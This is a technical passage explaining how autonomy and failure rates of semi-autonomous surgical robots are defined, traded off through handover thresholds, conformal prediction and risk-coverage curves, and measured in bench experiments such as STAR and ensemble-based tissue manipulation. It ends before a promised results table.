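# Autonomy rate and failure rate in semi-autonomous surgical robots

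## Surgical robots that share work with a surgeon, and the two rates

A surgical robot is a computer-controlled machine that holds and moves instruments inside a patient's body. Most of the robots now in hospitals are teleoperated, which means the surgeon controls every movement. The surgeon sits at a console and moves two hand controls, and the robot's arms copy the motion, often at a smaller scale and without the hand's tremor. Surgeons performed about 3.15 million procedures worldwide in 2025 with the da Vinci, the best-known teleoperated robot, according to *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026).

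An autonomous surgical robot's software uses camera images and other measurements to compute each motion, then sends it to the arms while the surgeon watches. Semi-autonomous robots carry out some steps of an operation this way and leave others to a surgeon. Their designers face a trade-off, because a robot that hands over control less readily when uncertain completes more of the work alone but also fails more often. The autonomy rate is the share of the work the robot does with no human help, and the failure rate is the share of the work that ends in failure, whoever was in control.

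A surgical robot's appearance is a poor guide to whether a surgeon or software controls its movements. In July 2026, UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* described two gallbladder removals in live animals, one by a humanoid robot with a human assistant and one by two humanoids side by side. Surgeons at a console steered the robots throughout. According to *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026), the surgeons used ordinary hand-held instruments to close off the duct and the artery because no clip applier existed that the robots could hold. Yee and colleagues used two plain industrial-style arms to remove the appendix from live rabbits. A neural network trained on recordings of a surgeon's hand movements computed the arms' motion, and the surgeon told the software which phase of the operation had begun. The network completed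 the operation in three of four animals.

### The levels of autonomy

Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed a scale from 0 to 5 that much of the later literature has adopted or adapted. A level 0 robot only follows commands, which includes teleoperation even if the robot scales down the surgeon's motion. A level 1 robot gives some mechanical guidance while the surgeon keeps continuous control. At level 2 the surgeon's control is discrete. For example, the surgeon indicates where a row of stitches should go, and the robot sews it while the surgeon monitors and intervenes as needed. A level 3 robot generates strategies for a task, and the surgeon selects one or approves the robot's selection. A level 4 robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision, which Yang and colleagues compared to a surgeon in training operating under a senior one. A level 5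 robot performs a whole operation without needing a human. This was science fiction in 2017, and Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026; a different Yang), in *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*, still counted it as unreached.

A later version of the scale, in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024), adds that a level 4 robot may ask the surgeon for help if conditions change so much during the operation that its uncertainty exceeds the limits for guaranteed safety. The surgeon then takes control temporarily or supplies more information. The same definition requires a level 4 robot to be able to finish the procedure without the surgeon, which is hard to reconcile with a request made because the robot cannot safely continue. A robot can also ask for help without reaching level 4. Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025), in *Early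 Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, built one that performs a single task, pulling tissue into a required shape, and requests a human when its estimated uncertainty crosses a set limit.

Lee and colleagues also applied their scale to the 49 surgical robots they found in US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records from 2015 to 2023. They placed 42 at level 1, four at level 2, three at level 3 and none higher. These counts depend on how the levels are defined. Lee and colleagues reserved level 0 for surgery without a robot, so their level 1 includes the teleoperated machines that Yang and colleagues had put at level 0. A January 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, still classes most commercial systems as level 0.

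### Robots in hospitals and in laboratories in 2026

Some surgical robots already cut tissue without a surgeon's hand guiding them. In orthopaedic bone milling, as Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026) describe in *Surgery 4.0*, the surgeon approves a plan made before the operation and matches it to the patient's anatomy on the table, and the robot then removes bone to make room for an implant. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye, and the lasers cut a flap and reshape the tissue beneath it. Both kinds of machine run a programmed sequence under supervision and have a clinical record. Gumbs and colleagues rate them at level 4, whereas Lee and colleagues rate one bone-milling robot, the TSolution One, at level 3. The lower rating fits the wording of the scale better, since the surgeon has approved the plan and the machine makes no medical decision while it cuts.

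Soft tissue is harder for robots than bone. Bone keeps the shape it had on the scan, but a gallbladder or a loop of bowel deforms when an instrument touches it, and its stiffness varies between patients. A robot must therefore choose its next motion from what it sees, and the most flexible systems learn to do this from examples. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported success in the clipping and cutting portion of gallbladder removal on all eight pig gallbladders tested, with no human intervention. The work was ex vivo, meaning on tissue taken from a body. According to *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a systematic review of August 2026, research on soft tissue mostly aims at levels 2 and 3. Another review, *From the operating room to the cloud*, describes the evidence on artificial intelligence performing parts of operations as still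 predominantly preclinical.

### Handover, takeover and correction

Human interventions include handovers, takeovers and corrections, and the differences between them matter for counting. In a *handover*, the robot's software estimates its uncertainty about the next action, and if the estimate exceeds a set threshold, the robot asks the surgeon to take control. In a *takeover*, the surgeon takes control without a request. Thompson and colleagues point out that relying on takeovers requires someone to watch the robot continuously and predict correctly what it is about to do. In a *correction*, a human helps briefly after a step has gone wrong, and the robot then carries on.

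A step still counts as autonomous if the robot recovers from its own mistake without human help. Video on the *SRT-H* (2025) project page shows a clip applier overshooting its target and a grasper missing the gallbladder. In each case, a second layer of the robot's software issued a new instruction and the arm tried again without a person's help. Readers may well want to know how often this happened.

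### The two rates and the four outcomes

Each rate is a share of all attempted units, where a unit may be one stitch, one step, one trial or one whole procedure. The *autonomy rate* is the share of units that the robot carries out with no intervention, whether or not they succeed. The *autonomous success rate* is the share that the robot carries out successfully with no intervention. The *failure rate* is the share that end in failure, including those that fail under the surgeon's control.

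When a robot can hand over to the surgeon, each unit of work has one of four outcomes. Thompson and colleagues define these by combining what the robot did with what would have happened if it had worked alone.

| | Alone, the robot would succeed | Alone, the robot would fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot keeps the unit** | kept and succeeded (*a*) | missed failure (*b*) |
| **Robot hands the unit over** | unnecessary handover (*c*) | needed handover (*d*) |

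In the language of statistics a missed failure is a false negative of the robot's failure detector, and an unnecessary handover is a false positive. Write *N* for the total, *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, and *s* for the number of handed-over units that fail under the surgeon. If handovers are the only interventions, then:

- autonomy rate = (*a* + *b*) / *N*
- autonomous success rate = *a* / *N*
- failure rate = (*b* + *s*) / *N*

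The bottom row of the table is harder to fill in than the top one because once the surgeon has taken over a stitch, nobody sees how the robot would have done it. In a laboratory, experimenters can let the robot continue. Thompson and colleagues let theirs finish a manipulation for which it had requested help, and it failed. Doing this in a patient would be indefensible, so records from real operations can show how many handovers took place but not how many were necessary.

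The autonomous success rate also depends on what counts as an intervention. In the rabbit appendectomies of Yee and colleagues, the surgeon pressed a key to set each phase because the software meant to recognise the phases had stopped working with the endoscope in use. The autonomous success rate per operation was zero if a keypress counts as human help, but as high as three in four if it counts as part of running the machine normally. Yee and colleagues do not claim full autonomy.

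### Ten stitches

Suppose a robot has to sew a wound with ten stitches. Working alone, it would sew seven correctly and fail at three. Instead, it attempts six, of which five succeed and one fails. It hands the other four to the surgeon, who completes them all. The robot would have sewn two of those four correctly. So *a* = 5, *b* = 1, *c* = 2, *d* = 2 and *s* = 0. Handing over stitches cuts the failures from three to one, but the robot completes five stitches by itself instead of seven.

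Suppose also that the robot asks before it starts each stitch and takes a minute per stitch, while the surgeon takes half a minute. An author could then use the word "autonomous" for any of the following percentages.

| What the author divides | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stitches kept, by all stitches (the autonomy rate) | 6 / 10 | 60% |
| Stitches kept and sewn correctly, by all stitches (the autonomous success rate) | 5 / 10 | 50% |
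| Stitches kept and sewn correctly, by stitches the robot could have sewn | 5 / 7 | 71% |
| Stitches kept and sewn correctly, by stitches kept | 5 / 6 | 83% |
| Minutes under robot control, by all minutes | 6 / 8 | 75% |
| Whole wounds sewn with no intervention, by all wounds | 0 / 1 | 0% |

All of these sums are correct, but only the first two use the number of attempted stitches as the denominator, so only they can be compared with a failure rate of one stitch in ten. The failure rate also depends on the unit being counted. If one bad stitch makes the wound leak, the failure rate per wound is 100%.

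The autonomy rate is generally lower when it is measured over longer units, because everything in a unit has to go right. If a robot completes each stitch without a handover 95% of the time, independently of the others, it completes a row of ten without one only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). The SRT-H paper describes failures compounding in the same way, with a longer procedure more likely to include a step that goes wrong.

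A time-based intervention rate can differ widely depending on how trials are combined. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robots that handle objects, calculates the share of time steps with an active intervention in each trial, then averages those shares across trials. *I3L* (2026), a study of mobile robots with arms, uses this method in one analysis but pools the time steps from all trials in another. If a human controls the robot for one minute of a ten-minute trial and for all of a one-minute trial, the average share is 55%, while the pooled share is 2 minutes in 11, or 18%. *I3L* also counts takeovers, but only when human control begins, so two neighbouring stitches sewn during one period of surgeon control would count once.

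The choice of denominator has already mattered in surgical research. Thompson and colleagues ran 40 trials on chicken and beef tissue with the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot for research. They report that, with a threshold on one of their uncertainty measures, the system still allowed autonomous manipulation in "approximately 78.9% of the trials". Their table of outcomes shows that this is 15 of the 19 trials in which the robot would have succeeded alone. Out of all 40 trials, the robot worked autonomously in 17, an autonomy rate of 42.5%, and succeeded by itself in 15, an autonomous success rate of 37.5%. The 78.9% is a fair measure of how much useful work the failure detector left to the robot, but mistaking it for the autonomy rate would overstate that rate by nearly a factor of two. The failure rate, 5%, is a share of all 40 trials.

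### Why a level gives neither rate

A robot's level of autonomy does not give its autonomy rate or its failure rate. The scale is based partly on a technical report of the International Electrotechnical Commission, IEC/TR 60601-4-1, which describes a machine's autonomy through four functions, which are generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* presents the six levels as a simplification of that scheme. A level therefore describes how designers have divided these functions between surgeon and machine, not what happened in any operation. Lee and colleagues rate each robot by its highest capability, so a robot keeps its level even if surgeons rarely use that capability. They add that levels cannot fully classify risk, which depends on the procedure.

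A machine at a higher level does not necessarily have better rates either. A level 4 machine that takes on a whole operation may need help every time, while a level 2 machine that repeats one narrow, predictable action may need it once in a thousand attempts. Outside surgery, *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for chemistry, recommends publishing a human-intervention rate next to the level, because systems at the same nominal level can differ substantially in robustness and in how much they depend on people.

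A single robot's rates can vary in the same way. If an engineer lowers the stitching robot's threshold until it keeps only two stitches, both of which it sews well, its autonomy rate is 20% with no failures. If the engineer raises the threshold until the robot keeps nine, seven good and two bad, its autonomy rate is 90% and its failure rate is 20%. Either change requires editing only one number, and the robot's level stays the same. The right threshold depends on how much worse a failure is than a handover.

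## Theory: when a robot should hand a step to the surgeon

The theory of handovers began in pattern recognition, where a program sorts inputs such as images into classes. A program with a *reject option* can decline doubtful inputs and leave them to someone else. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for declining. The program estimates the probability that its answer is wrong and rejects the input if that probability exceeds a fixed threshold. If the estimates are correct, no other rule achieves the same error rate with fewer rejections.

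### The threshold rule

For a surgical robot, let *q* be the probability that the robot fails the next step if it keeps control, and *h* the probability that the surgeon fails the step after a handover. Let *F* be the cost of a failed step and *D* the cost of the handover itself, such as the delay and the interruption to the surgeon. If the robot keeps the step, the expected cost is *qF*. If it hands the step over, the expected cost is *hF* + *D*. Handing over is cheaper when *qF* > *hF* + *D*, and dividing by *F* gives the rule:

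hand over when *q* > *h* + *D*/*F*

The threshold depends on *D* and *F* only through their ratio. Suppose a failure is as bad as fifty handovers, so that *D*/*F* is 2%, and the surgeon fails 1% of steps after a handover. The threshold is then 3%. A robot with a 2.5% chance of failing should keep the step even though the surgeon would be more likely to succeed, because a handover would lower the risk of failure by 1.5 percentage points but would itself be as bad as a 2-point increase in that risk.

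Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that when handovers carry no penalty, the best policy for a program that classifies inputs alongside a human expert is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the program to be right. They note that a penalty for consulting the expert is easy to add, and adding it gives the rule above. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) uses the same condition for software that learns when to consult experts. A consultation is worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss by more than the penalty.

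The handover penalty, *D*, can vary. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies experts who can handle only a limited number of cases, so the penalty for deferring depends on the current state of the system. A surgeon who watches one robot is usually free to take control. If one surgeon watched several robots, a handover from one could make another wait, and *D* would rise.

Once the robot has divided the work, a simple identity gives the failure rate of robot and surgeon together:

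system failure rate = share kept × failure rate on kept units + share handed over × surgeon's failure rate on those units

For the ten stitches described earlier, this is 0.6 × 1/6 + 0.4 × 0, or 10%. A larger example shows how much it matters which steps the robot hands over. Suppose an operation programme contains 900 easy steps and 100 hard ones. The robot would fail on 0.5% of the easy steps and 12% of the hard ones. The surgeon would fail on 1% of either kind, and each handover again counts as a fiftieth of a failure.

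| Policy | Handovers | Expected failures | Total cost, in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot keeps every step | 0 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| Robot hands over the 100 hard steps | 100 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Robot hands over 100 steps at random | 100 | 15.85 | 17.85 |
| Surgeon does every step after a handover | 1,000 | 10 | 30 |

The threshold rule selects the second policy because 12% is above the 3% threshold and 0.5% is below it. Under this policy, the robot and surgeon together fail less often than either would alone. Handing over steps at random also reduces failures slightly, but not enough to be worthwhile.

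### When the surgeon finds the step hard too

Chow's fixed threshold makes sense only if the person receiving the rejected cases is equally good at all of them. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, dropped that assumption and called the result *learning to defer*. They proved that if the human's expected loss is the same on every case, learning to defer reduces to the reject option, with a rejection penalty equal to the human's loss plus any penalty for deferring, or *h* + *D*/*F* in the notation used here. If *h* varies from step to step, the threshold has to vary with it.

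Madras and colleagues give the example of a program that detects melanoma and is poor at recognising tumours without pigment. A reject option would pass those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the program should answer despite its uncertainty.

The same thing can happen in the 1,000 steps above. If blood hiding the tissue is what makes the hard steps hard, the surgeon might fail 10% of them instead of 1%. The threshold for those steps then rises to 12%, which equals the robot's own failure rate, so handing them over has no net benefit. A robot with a fixed threshold of 3% would still request a handover for all 100, and its designers might count every request as a success of the detector. Stopping, improving the view or changing the surgical plan could help more than a handover, but a rule that only chooses between the robot and the surgeon doesn't include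 these options.

The surgeon's abilities also affect what the robot should learn. Mozannar and Sontag describe a classifier too simple to fit two groups of cases at once, paired with an expert who is perfect on the larger group. The classifier does badly on both groups when trained alone, but training it together with the deferral rule lets it specialise in the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. Joint training matters most when data or model capacity is limited. This suggests that a robot trained to have the highest success rate by itself may work less well with a surgeon than one trained on the steps it will perform itself.

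### The risk-coverage curve

In practice nobody knows *q*, so the robot can only compare its failure detector's uncertainty score with the threshold. To test the detector, an engineer can move the threshold through its whole range and plot the failure rate on the units the robot keeps against the share it keeps, called "coverage". This plot is the *risk-coverage curve*. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) points out that the quality of such a system depends on how well its score ranks inputs by the likelihood of a correct answer.

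Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, with a smaller area being better. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of programs that check scientific claims, also reports the risk at 80% and 90% coverage. For a surgical robot, risk at a stated coverage is more useful than the area, because the robot will operate at one threshold and the area includes many that no surgeon would choose.

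Two reference lines help in reading the curve. A robot that hands over units at random keeps the same mix of easy and hard ones on average, so its average failure rate on kept units is the same at every coverage, which gives a flat line. A robot that predicts its failures perfectly hands over every unit it would fail before any it would complete. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give the formula for this limit. If the robot alone would succeed on a share *a* of all units, the failure rate on kept units is zero up to coverage *a*, and 1 − *a*/*c* at any higher coverage *c*.

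The stitching robot would have sewn seven of its ten stitches correctly. It kept six and handed the other four to the surgeon. With a perfect detector, none of the six kept stitches would have failed, and with random handovers, 30% would have failed on average. The robot failed one of the six, or 17%, so its detector was better than chance but well short of perfect.

A detector must beat random handovers, because giving work to a better operator prevents failures even if the work is chosen arbitrarily. If the robot had picked four stitches at random for a surgeon who never fails, the expected number of failures would have dropped from 3 to 1.8. The detector reduced it to 1, so more than half of the improvement came from the surgeon sewing four stitches, regardless of which ones. A lower failure rate after handovers are introduced is weak evidence for a detector unless the experimenters compare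 the detector with random handovers of the same number of units.

Chow's analysis also links the curve to the threshold rule. If the scores are true failure probabilities, raising the threshold slightly adds units whose chance of failure equals the threshold. The threshold should therefore rise only until that chance reaches *h* + *D*/*F*. Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates at different thresholds, without counting errors. This would be valuable in surgery, where failures are rare, but any error in the probabilities would carry over into the calculated rate.

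### Miscalibrated uncertainty

A score is *calibrated* if steps scored at 3% fail 3% of the time. A risk-coverage curve depends only on how the scores rank the steps, but a robot that compares *q* with 3% needs calibrated scores. If steps scored at 2% fail 6% of the time, the robot performs them all itself, and the expected loss on each is 6% of a failure, compared with 3% for a handover.

Engineers can correct such scores by comparing them with recorded outcomes. Rabanser and Papernot found that the usual corrections, which rescale the scores without changing their order, do little to bring the curve closer to the perfect limit. These corrections help engineers set the right threshold. To separate good steps from bad ones more cleanly, the detector needs better information about the step or a different way of using it.

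The score's reliability depends on where it comes from. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) proposes running several neural networks and returning control to the surgeon when the spread of their predictions indicates an unfamiliar situation. In *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) warn that such signals describe the model and only indirectly the task. If there are two good ways to place a needle, the networks' predictions differ and the robot hands over unnecessarily. If all the networks have learned the same mistake, their predictions match and the robot continues. In the survey's comparison, checks that rely on people or explicit task criteria are more credible, but human judgments are expensive, and explicit criteria depend on accurate measurements and sound physical assumptions.

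### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that sets a threshold from recorded examples without requiring calibrated scores. Suppose an engineer has recorded *N* failures and the detector's score shortly before each. If the next failure comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the *N* + 1 scores. If the threshold is just below the lowest recorded score, the detector will miss the next failure with probability at most 1/(*N* + 1).

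Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, applied this reasoning to driver warnings and robotic grasping. They kept the share of unsafe situations that pass without an alert at or below a chosen value *ε*, using about 1/*ε* unsafe examples. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, developed a version for cases with only about 25 examples. A person watches recordings of the robot and stops each one when the robot becomes unsafe. Twenty-five failures can support a limit of 1 in 26, or about 4%. A limit of 1% requires 99 failures, and a robot that fails one step in a hundred would need about 9,900 steps to produce them.

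These limits apply to the share of failures that the detector misses, not to unnecessary handovers. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a system trivially meets any limit if it always raises an alarm. The number of unnecessary alarms needed to meet a limit depends on the quality of the score.

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a person for help. Their system, KnowNo, has a language model propose several next actions and rate each one. The system then discards actions rated below a threshold computed from up to 400 labelled examples. If one action remains, the robot performs it, and if several remain, it asks a person to choose. This guarantees that the robot completes at least a chosen share of tasks. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrated the threshold on the lowest rating that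 the correct action received anywhere in the sequence, so that the guarantee covers the whole task.

In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated preferences. When it could ask for help, it completed 74% of 50 tasks, against a target of 75%. Without help, it completed 38%. It asked for help on 58% of steps and in 92% of trials, so its autonomy rate was 42% per step but only 8% per trial. In a separate test with a weaker language model, the share of correct plans stayed about the same because the person helped more often, with the help rate rising from 67% to 86%.

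KnowNo's guarantee rests on three assumptions: new tasks resemble the calibration tasks, the person answers correctly, and the robot can carry out the chosen action. The second assumption amounts to setting *h* to zero. The third did not always hold in an office kitchen experiment. With a target of 85%, the robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of tasks. In surgery, choosing the right action is often easier than carrying it out.

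Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, removed the assumption of perfect execution. Their software samples ten possible motions, predicts the result of each and describes the results in words. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, then compares the descriptions with the instruction and can also select "none of the above". The robot acts if one suitable result remains, asks a question if several do, and requests physical help if only "none of the above" is left. When the robot placed a cup in a bin, people supplied 6% of the time steps, compared with 10% when they chose when to step in and 16% when disagreement between networks triggered the request. For inserting a block, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%. The guarantee still depends on accurate predictions and descriptions, which would be hard to achieve for tissue that stretches and bleeds.

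Surgical applications of conformal prediction are at an earlier stage. In *Conformal forecasting for surgical instrument trajectory*, Sangalli, Sarwin and colleagues (2025) put intervals around predictions of where an instrument will move next, and describe this as the first use of the method in surgical guidance. *Affordance-Based Disambiguation of Surgical Instructions for Collaborative Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2025) applies the method to ambiguous spoken requests to a robotic assistant and reports resolving 58.3% of them. Neither result yet provides a guarantee about failed surgical steps. For example, an interval can contain the instrument's actual path even when the stitch fails.

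### Unfamiliar tissue

All these guarantees require the new case to be *exchangeable* with the recorded ones, meaning that the cases would be equally likely to occur in any order. An inflamed gallbladder does not meet this condition if the robot was calibrated on healthy ones. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) lists further difficulties common in robotics: successive measurements depend on each other, conditions change over time, and experts label only some of the data.

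*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested failure detectors on an ordinary robot arm after changing the objects, lighting, clutter and starting positions. Detectors were scored by F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were justified. For one of the two control policies, an existing detector scored 0.41, averaged over nine threshold settings, while flagging every run as a failure would have scored 0.73. Adding altered scenes and instructions to the training and calibration data raised the detector's score only to 0.54. For the other policy, the improved detector scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for flagging every run. Flagging every run gets a high F1 when most runs fail, as they did here, but the result still shows that a threshold set under familiar conditions may be of little use elsewhere.

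Even with exchangeable data, missed failures may come in clusters, because the guarantee from Luo and colleagues limits the chance of a miss in each unsafe situation but allows misses to be correlated. They consider this acceptable for a single driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but less reassuring for a company with a large fleet. A hospital group is more like the company. If its robots share software, one unusual kind of tissue could cause the detector to miss failures in every operating room where it appears.

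### Twenty steps in a row

Missed failures accumulate over a procedure just as handovers do. Consider a robot that would fail 2% of steps alone and whose detector catches nine in ten of those failures. It has missed failures on 0.2% of steps and needed handovers on 1.8%. Add unnecessary handovers on another 0.2%, and it hands over 2% of steps in total. If the steps are independent, a procedure of 20 steps gives:

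- no handover: 0.98^20, or about 67% of procedures
- at least one missed failure: 1 − 0.998^20, or about 4% of procedures
- every step completed by the robot without a handover or a failure: 0.978^20, or about 64% of procedures

A detector that catches 90% of failures thus leaves one procedure in 25 with a failure that the surgeon was not asked to prevent. To get below one procedure in 100, the detector would have to miss failures on no more than about one step in 2,000 (0.05%).

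The 4% would not rise noticeably if the steps were not independent, because the share of procedures with a missed failure cannot exceed 20 × 0.2% = 4%. If failures cluster in a few difficult patients, the share is lower, but those patients suffer several each. The 67% depends more on independence. With the same 2% handover rate per step, it could be as low as 60% if no procedure had more than one handover, or much higher if handovers clustered.

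The calculation assumes that the rates per step stay the same throughout the procedure. Thompson and colleagues note that robots trained on recorded demonstrations are prone to compounding errors. A slightly misplaced grasp puts the tissue in a position the demonstrations did not cover, where the next error is more likely. Rates measured on separate steps, each starting from a clean position, will then be too optimistic for a whole operation.

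### Errors noticed too late to undo

The threshold rule is based only on the next step. In *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021) call such rules myopic, since deferring too late can cause irreversible harm. Their method compares the long-term results of deferring now and waiting one more step, allowing for further deferrals later. It defers now if waiting is sufficiently likely to be worse, after accounting for the penalty for deferring.

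Suppose the robot has a 1% chance of failing its next cut. This is below the 3% threshold, so it keeps the step. But the cut will cause bleeding that hides the tissue, which raises the surgeon's chance of failing the following step from 1% to 6%. Counting the handover as 2% of a failure, the expected loss is about 1% + 6% + 2% = 9% of a failure if the robot makes the cut first, and 1% + 1% + 2% = 4% if the surgeon takes both steps. The robot should therefore hand over before the cut, even though it would probably make the cut correctly. To do so, it needs a model of how its actions change the surgeon's chance of failure, which is much harder to obtain than an estimate of its own next error.

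A surgeon cannot repair some errors. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied a program that starts without knowing which actions are safe and can learn only by asking a mentor. They list surgical robots among the machines that should not learn by trying everything. Because one irreparable error ruins the outcome, the program's overall chance of avoiding such an error is the product of its chances at every step. They proved that, in general, any such program must either keep asking at a rate that does not fall toward zero or become nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case.

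Their positive result also requires the mentor's behaviour to be simple enough to learn, and an action that was safe in one situation to be nearly as safe in a similar one. The program can then ask for help less and less often while the total risk it adds to the mentor's approaches zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) builds on the same idea with a program that acts if its situation is close to one it has asked about before and otherwise asks. Measuring closeness is the hard part for a surgical robot. Two patches of tissue can look alike to the camera when only one has an artery beneath it, and a robot that treats them as the same situation will act without asking the surgeon.

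## Bench experiments in which the robot asks for help

The threshold rule is useful only if a robot can predict which steps it is likely to fail. Engineers have tested this on the bench by having surgical robots cut pig fat, sew synthetic tissue and stretch pieces of meat, with a person ready to help.

### STAR: sharing a cut, then asking about stitches

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) is a research robot arm that carries a cutting or sewing tool and plans its movements from camera images. In *A Confidence-Based Shared Control Strategy for the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR)* (2018), it used an electrocautery tool, which cuts with electrically generated heat, to cut along a flat pattern on pig fat samples. Blood hid part of the pattern from the cameras.

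The engineers first measured how closely a human operator followed the pattern and how closely the robot followed it alone. They used these measurements to build a confidence model for each and a function that divided control between them. A related patent, *Confidence-Based Robotically-Assisted Surgery System* (2021), describes an operator steering the tool while the software computes its own commands in parallel. The system combines the two using estimates of the error each is likely to make. Axel Krieger, who led the research, told Maryland Today that control goes to the surgeon or the robot depending on how well each can perform the next step.

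Compared with manual control, shared control improved cutting accuracy by 6.4% and reduced the operator's work time to 44% of the manual time. The design is close to the theory of learning to defer because it models the human's errors as well as the robot's. However, its results don't give an autonomy rate or a failure rate. The human and robot may both be steering at any moment, so the work doesn't divide into units that the robot either kept or handed over, and the 44% only compares working times.

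In 2021 the STAR group tested a version of its robot that could ask for help with individual stitches. The robot closed synthetic models of the vaginal cuff, the opening that remains at the top of the vagina after a surgeon removes the uterus. Before each stitch, the software predicted whether the robot could place it correctly alone. If its confidence was high, the robot sewed the stitch. Otherwise, it asked the operator to help adjust the position. With help on 25% of stitches, the robot placed 98.1% correctly, compared with 85.4% when it worked alone. The predictions were right 94.74% of the time, though a program that always predicted success would have been right about 85% of the time.

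*Autonomous System for Vaginal Cuff Closure via Model-Based Planning and Markerless Tracking* (Kam, Wei and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by the same group, gives the count behind the 25% as 13 of 52 stitches, so the autonomy rate per stitch was 75%. The 98.1% accuracy corresponds to 51 of 52, so the failure rate was about 2%. The 85.4% must come from a different set of stitches, because no whole number out of 52 gives that percentage.

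It is less clear how many of the 13 requests were necessary. Kam and colleagues describe these stitches in one place as failed placements and in another as needing repositioning by hand. If the robot would have failed on all 13, its success rate without help on this set was at most 75%. If its success rate without help was 85.4%, as in the other set, roughly half of the requests were unnecessary.

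The confidence estimate was still much better than chance. A robot that fails 14.6% of stitches would have a failure rate of about 11% if it handed a random quarter of all stitches to a perfect operator. The observed rate was 2%, although this is based on a single failed stitch.

The 2023 follow-up tested a new planner designed to reduce the failures. The old planner moved the tool to each stitch position but kept it at the same angle, so it often fitted badly over a curved edge. The new planner tries many positions and angles in software, and favors those that put more tissue between the tool's jaws and make the tool hit less tissue. In a test without firing the needle, the jaws fitted over the edge at 35 of 36 planned positions (97%), compared with 66% for the old planner. The robot then closed four complete cuffs, and 97.7% of the stitches needed no repositioning. The one exception was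 at a fold in the tissue, where the needle could not have placed the stitch from the planned position.

Better planning lowered the whole risk-coverage curve. It made most of the handovers unnecessary because the robot had fewer bad stitches to hand over.

In the experiments that produced the 97.7%, a person had to approve each stage of every stitch, including the approach, the firing of the needle and the tensioning of the thread, to avoid failed placements. As with the keypresses in the rabbit appendectomies, the autonomy rate would be zero if these approvals counted as human help. Even if they don't count, the person could stop a bad stitch before the needle fired, so the figure does not measure how the robot would perform unwatched.

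### Five networks and a piece of chicken

Thompson and colleagues wanted to detect a failing manipulation from the robot's first movement. Their robot had to pull a piece of chicken or beef into a target shape. A neural network called DeformerNet received the tissue's current shape, the target shape and the point where the gripper held the tissue, and computed the next movement. The robot repeated this until the computed movement was almost zero. The network had learned entirely in simulation, from 11,566 manipulations of a soft box.

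The robot succeeded in all 20 trials on chicken with a good grasp and a simple target. It then succeeded in only one of 15 harder trials, in which the grasp was poor, the tissue had an unusual shape, or the target required several different movements in sequence, such as folding. This sharp split helps a failure detector, which only needs to recognise that a case is one of the harder ones.

To estimate uncertainty, Thompson and colleagues trained five copies of the network on the same data with different random starting weights. The robot followed the average of their answers, and the spread served as the uncertainty score, with separate values for position and rotation. They also tried Monte Carlo dropout, which needs only one network and repeats the calculation 100 times with random parts of it switched off. With dropout, the robot failed all ten trials on cases that the five-network ensemble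 handled well, so the remaining experiments used the ensemble.

Over 30 trials on chicken, the size of the networks' disagreement was a poor predictor of success, because its distribution was similar in successful and failed trials. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical, was 0.36 for position and 0.51 for rotation. The *change* in disagreement over the first movement separated the two groups much better, with divergences of 3.1 and 4.1. The disagreement tended to fall more sharply in successful trials.

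A plausible reason is that the size of the disagreement depends partly on the task. Five networks may differ by more millimetres on a large but easy pull than on a small movement that will not work. Subtracting each trial's starting value removes much of this dependence on the task. The remainder is a rough sign of whether the first movement brought the tissue into a state where the networks agree more on the next movement.

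The experimenters used the same 30 trials to set thresholds for the change in disagreement, −0.310 for position and −0.487 for rotation. Because the thresholds are negative, the robot continued only if disagreement fell by at least the threshold amount. Otherwise, a person completed the manipulation by teleoperation.

They then ran 20 new trials on chicken and 20 on beef, without adjusting the thresholds for beef. The counts below combine both tissues. In the last row, the robot hands over control if either score crosses its threshold.

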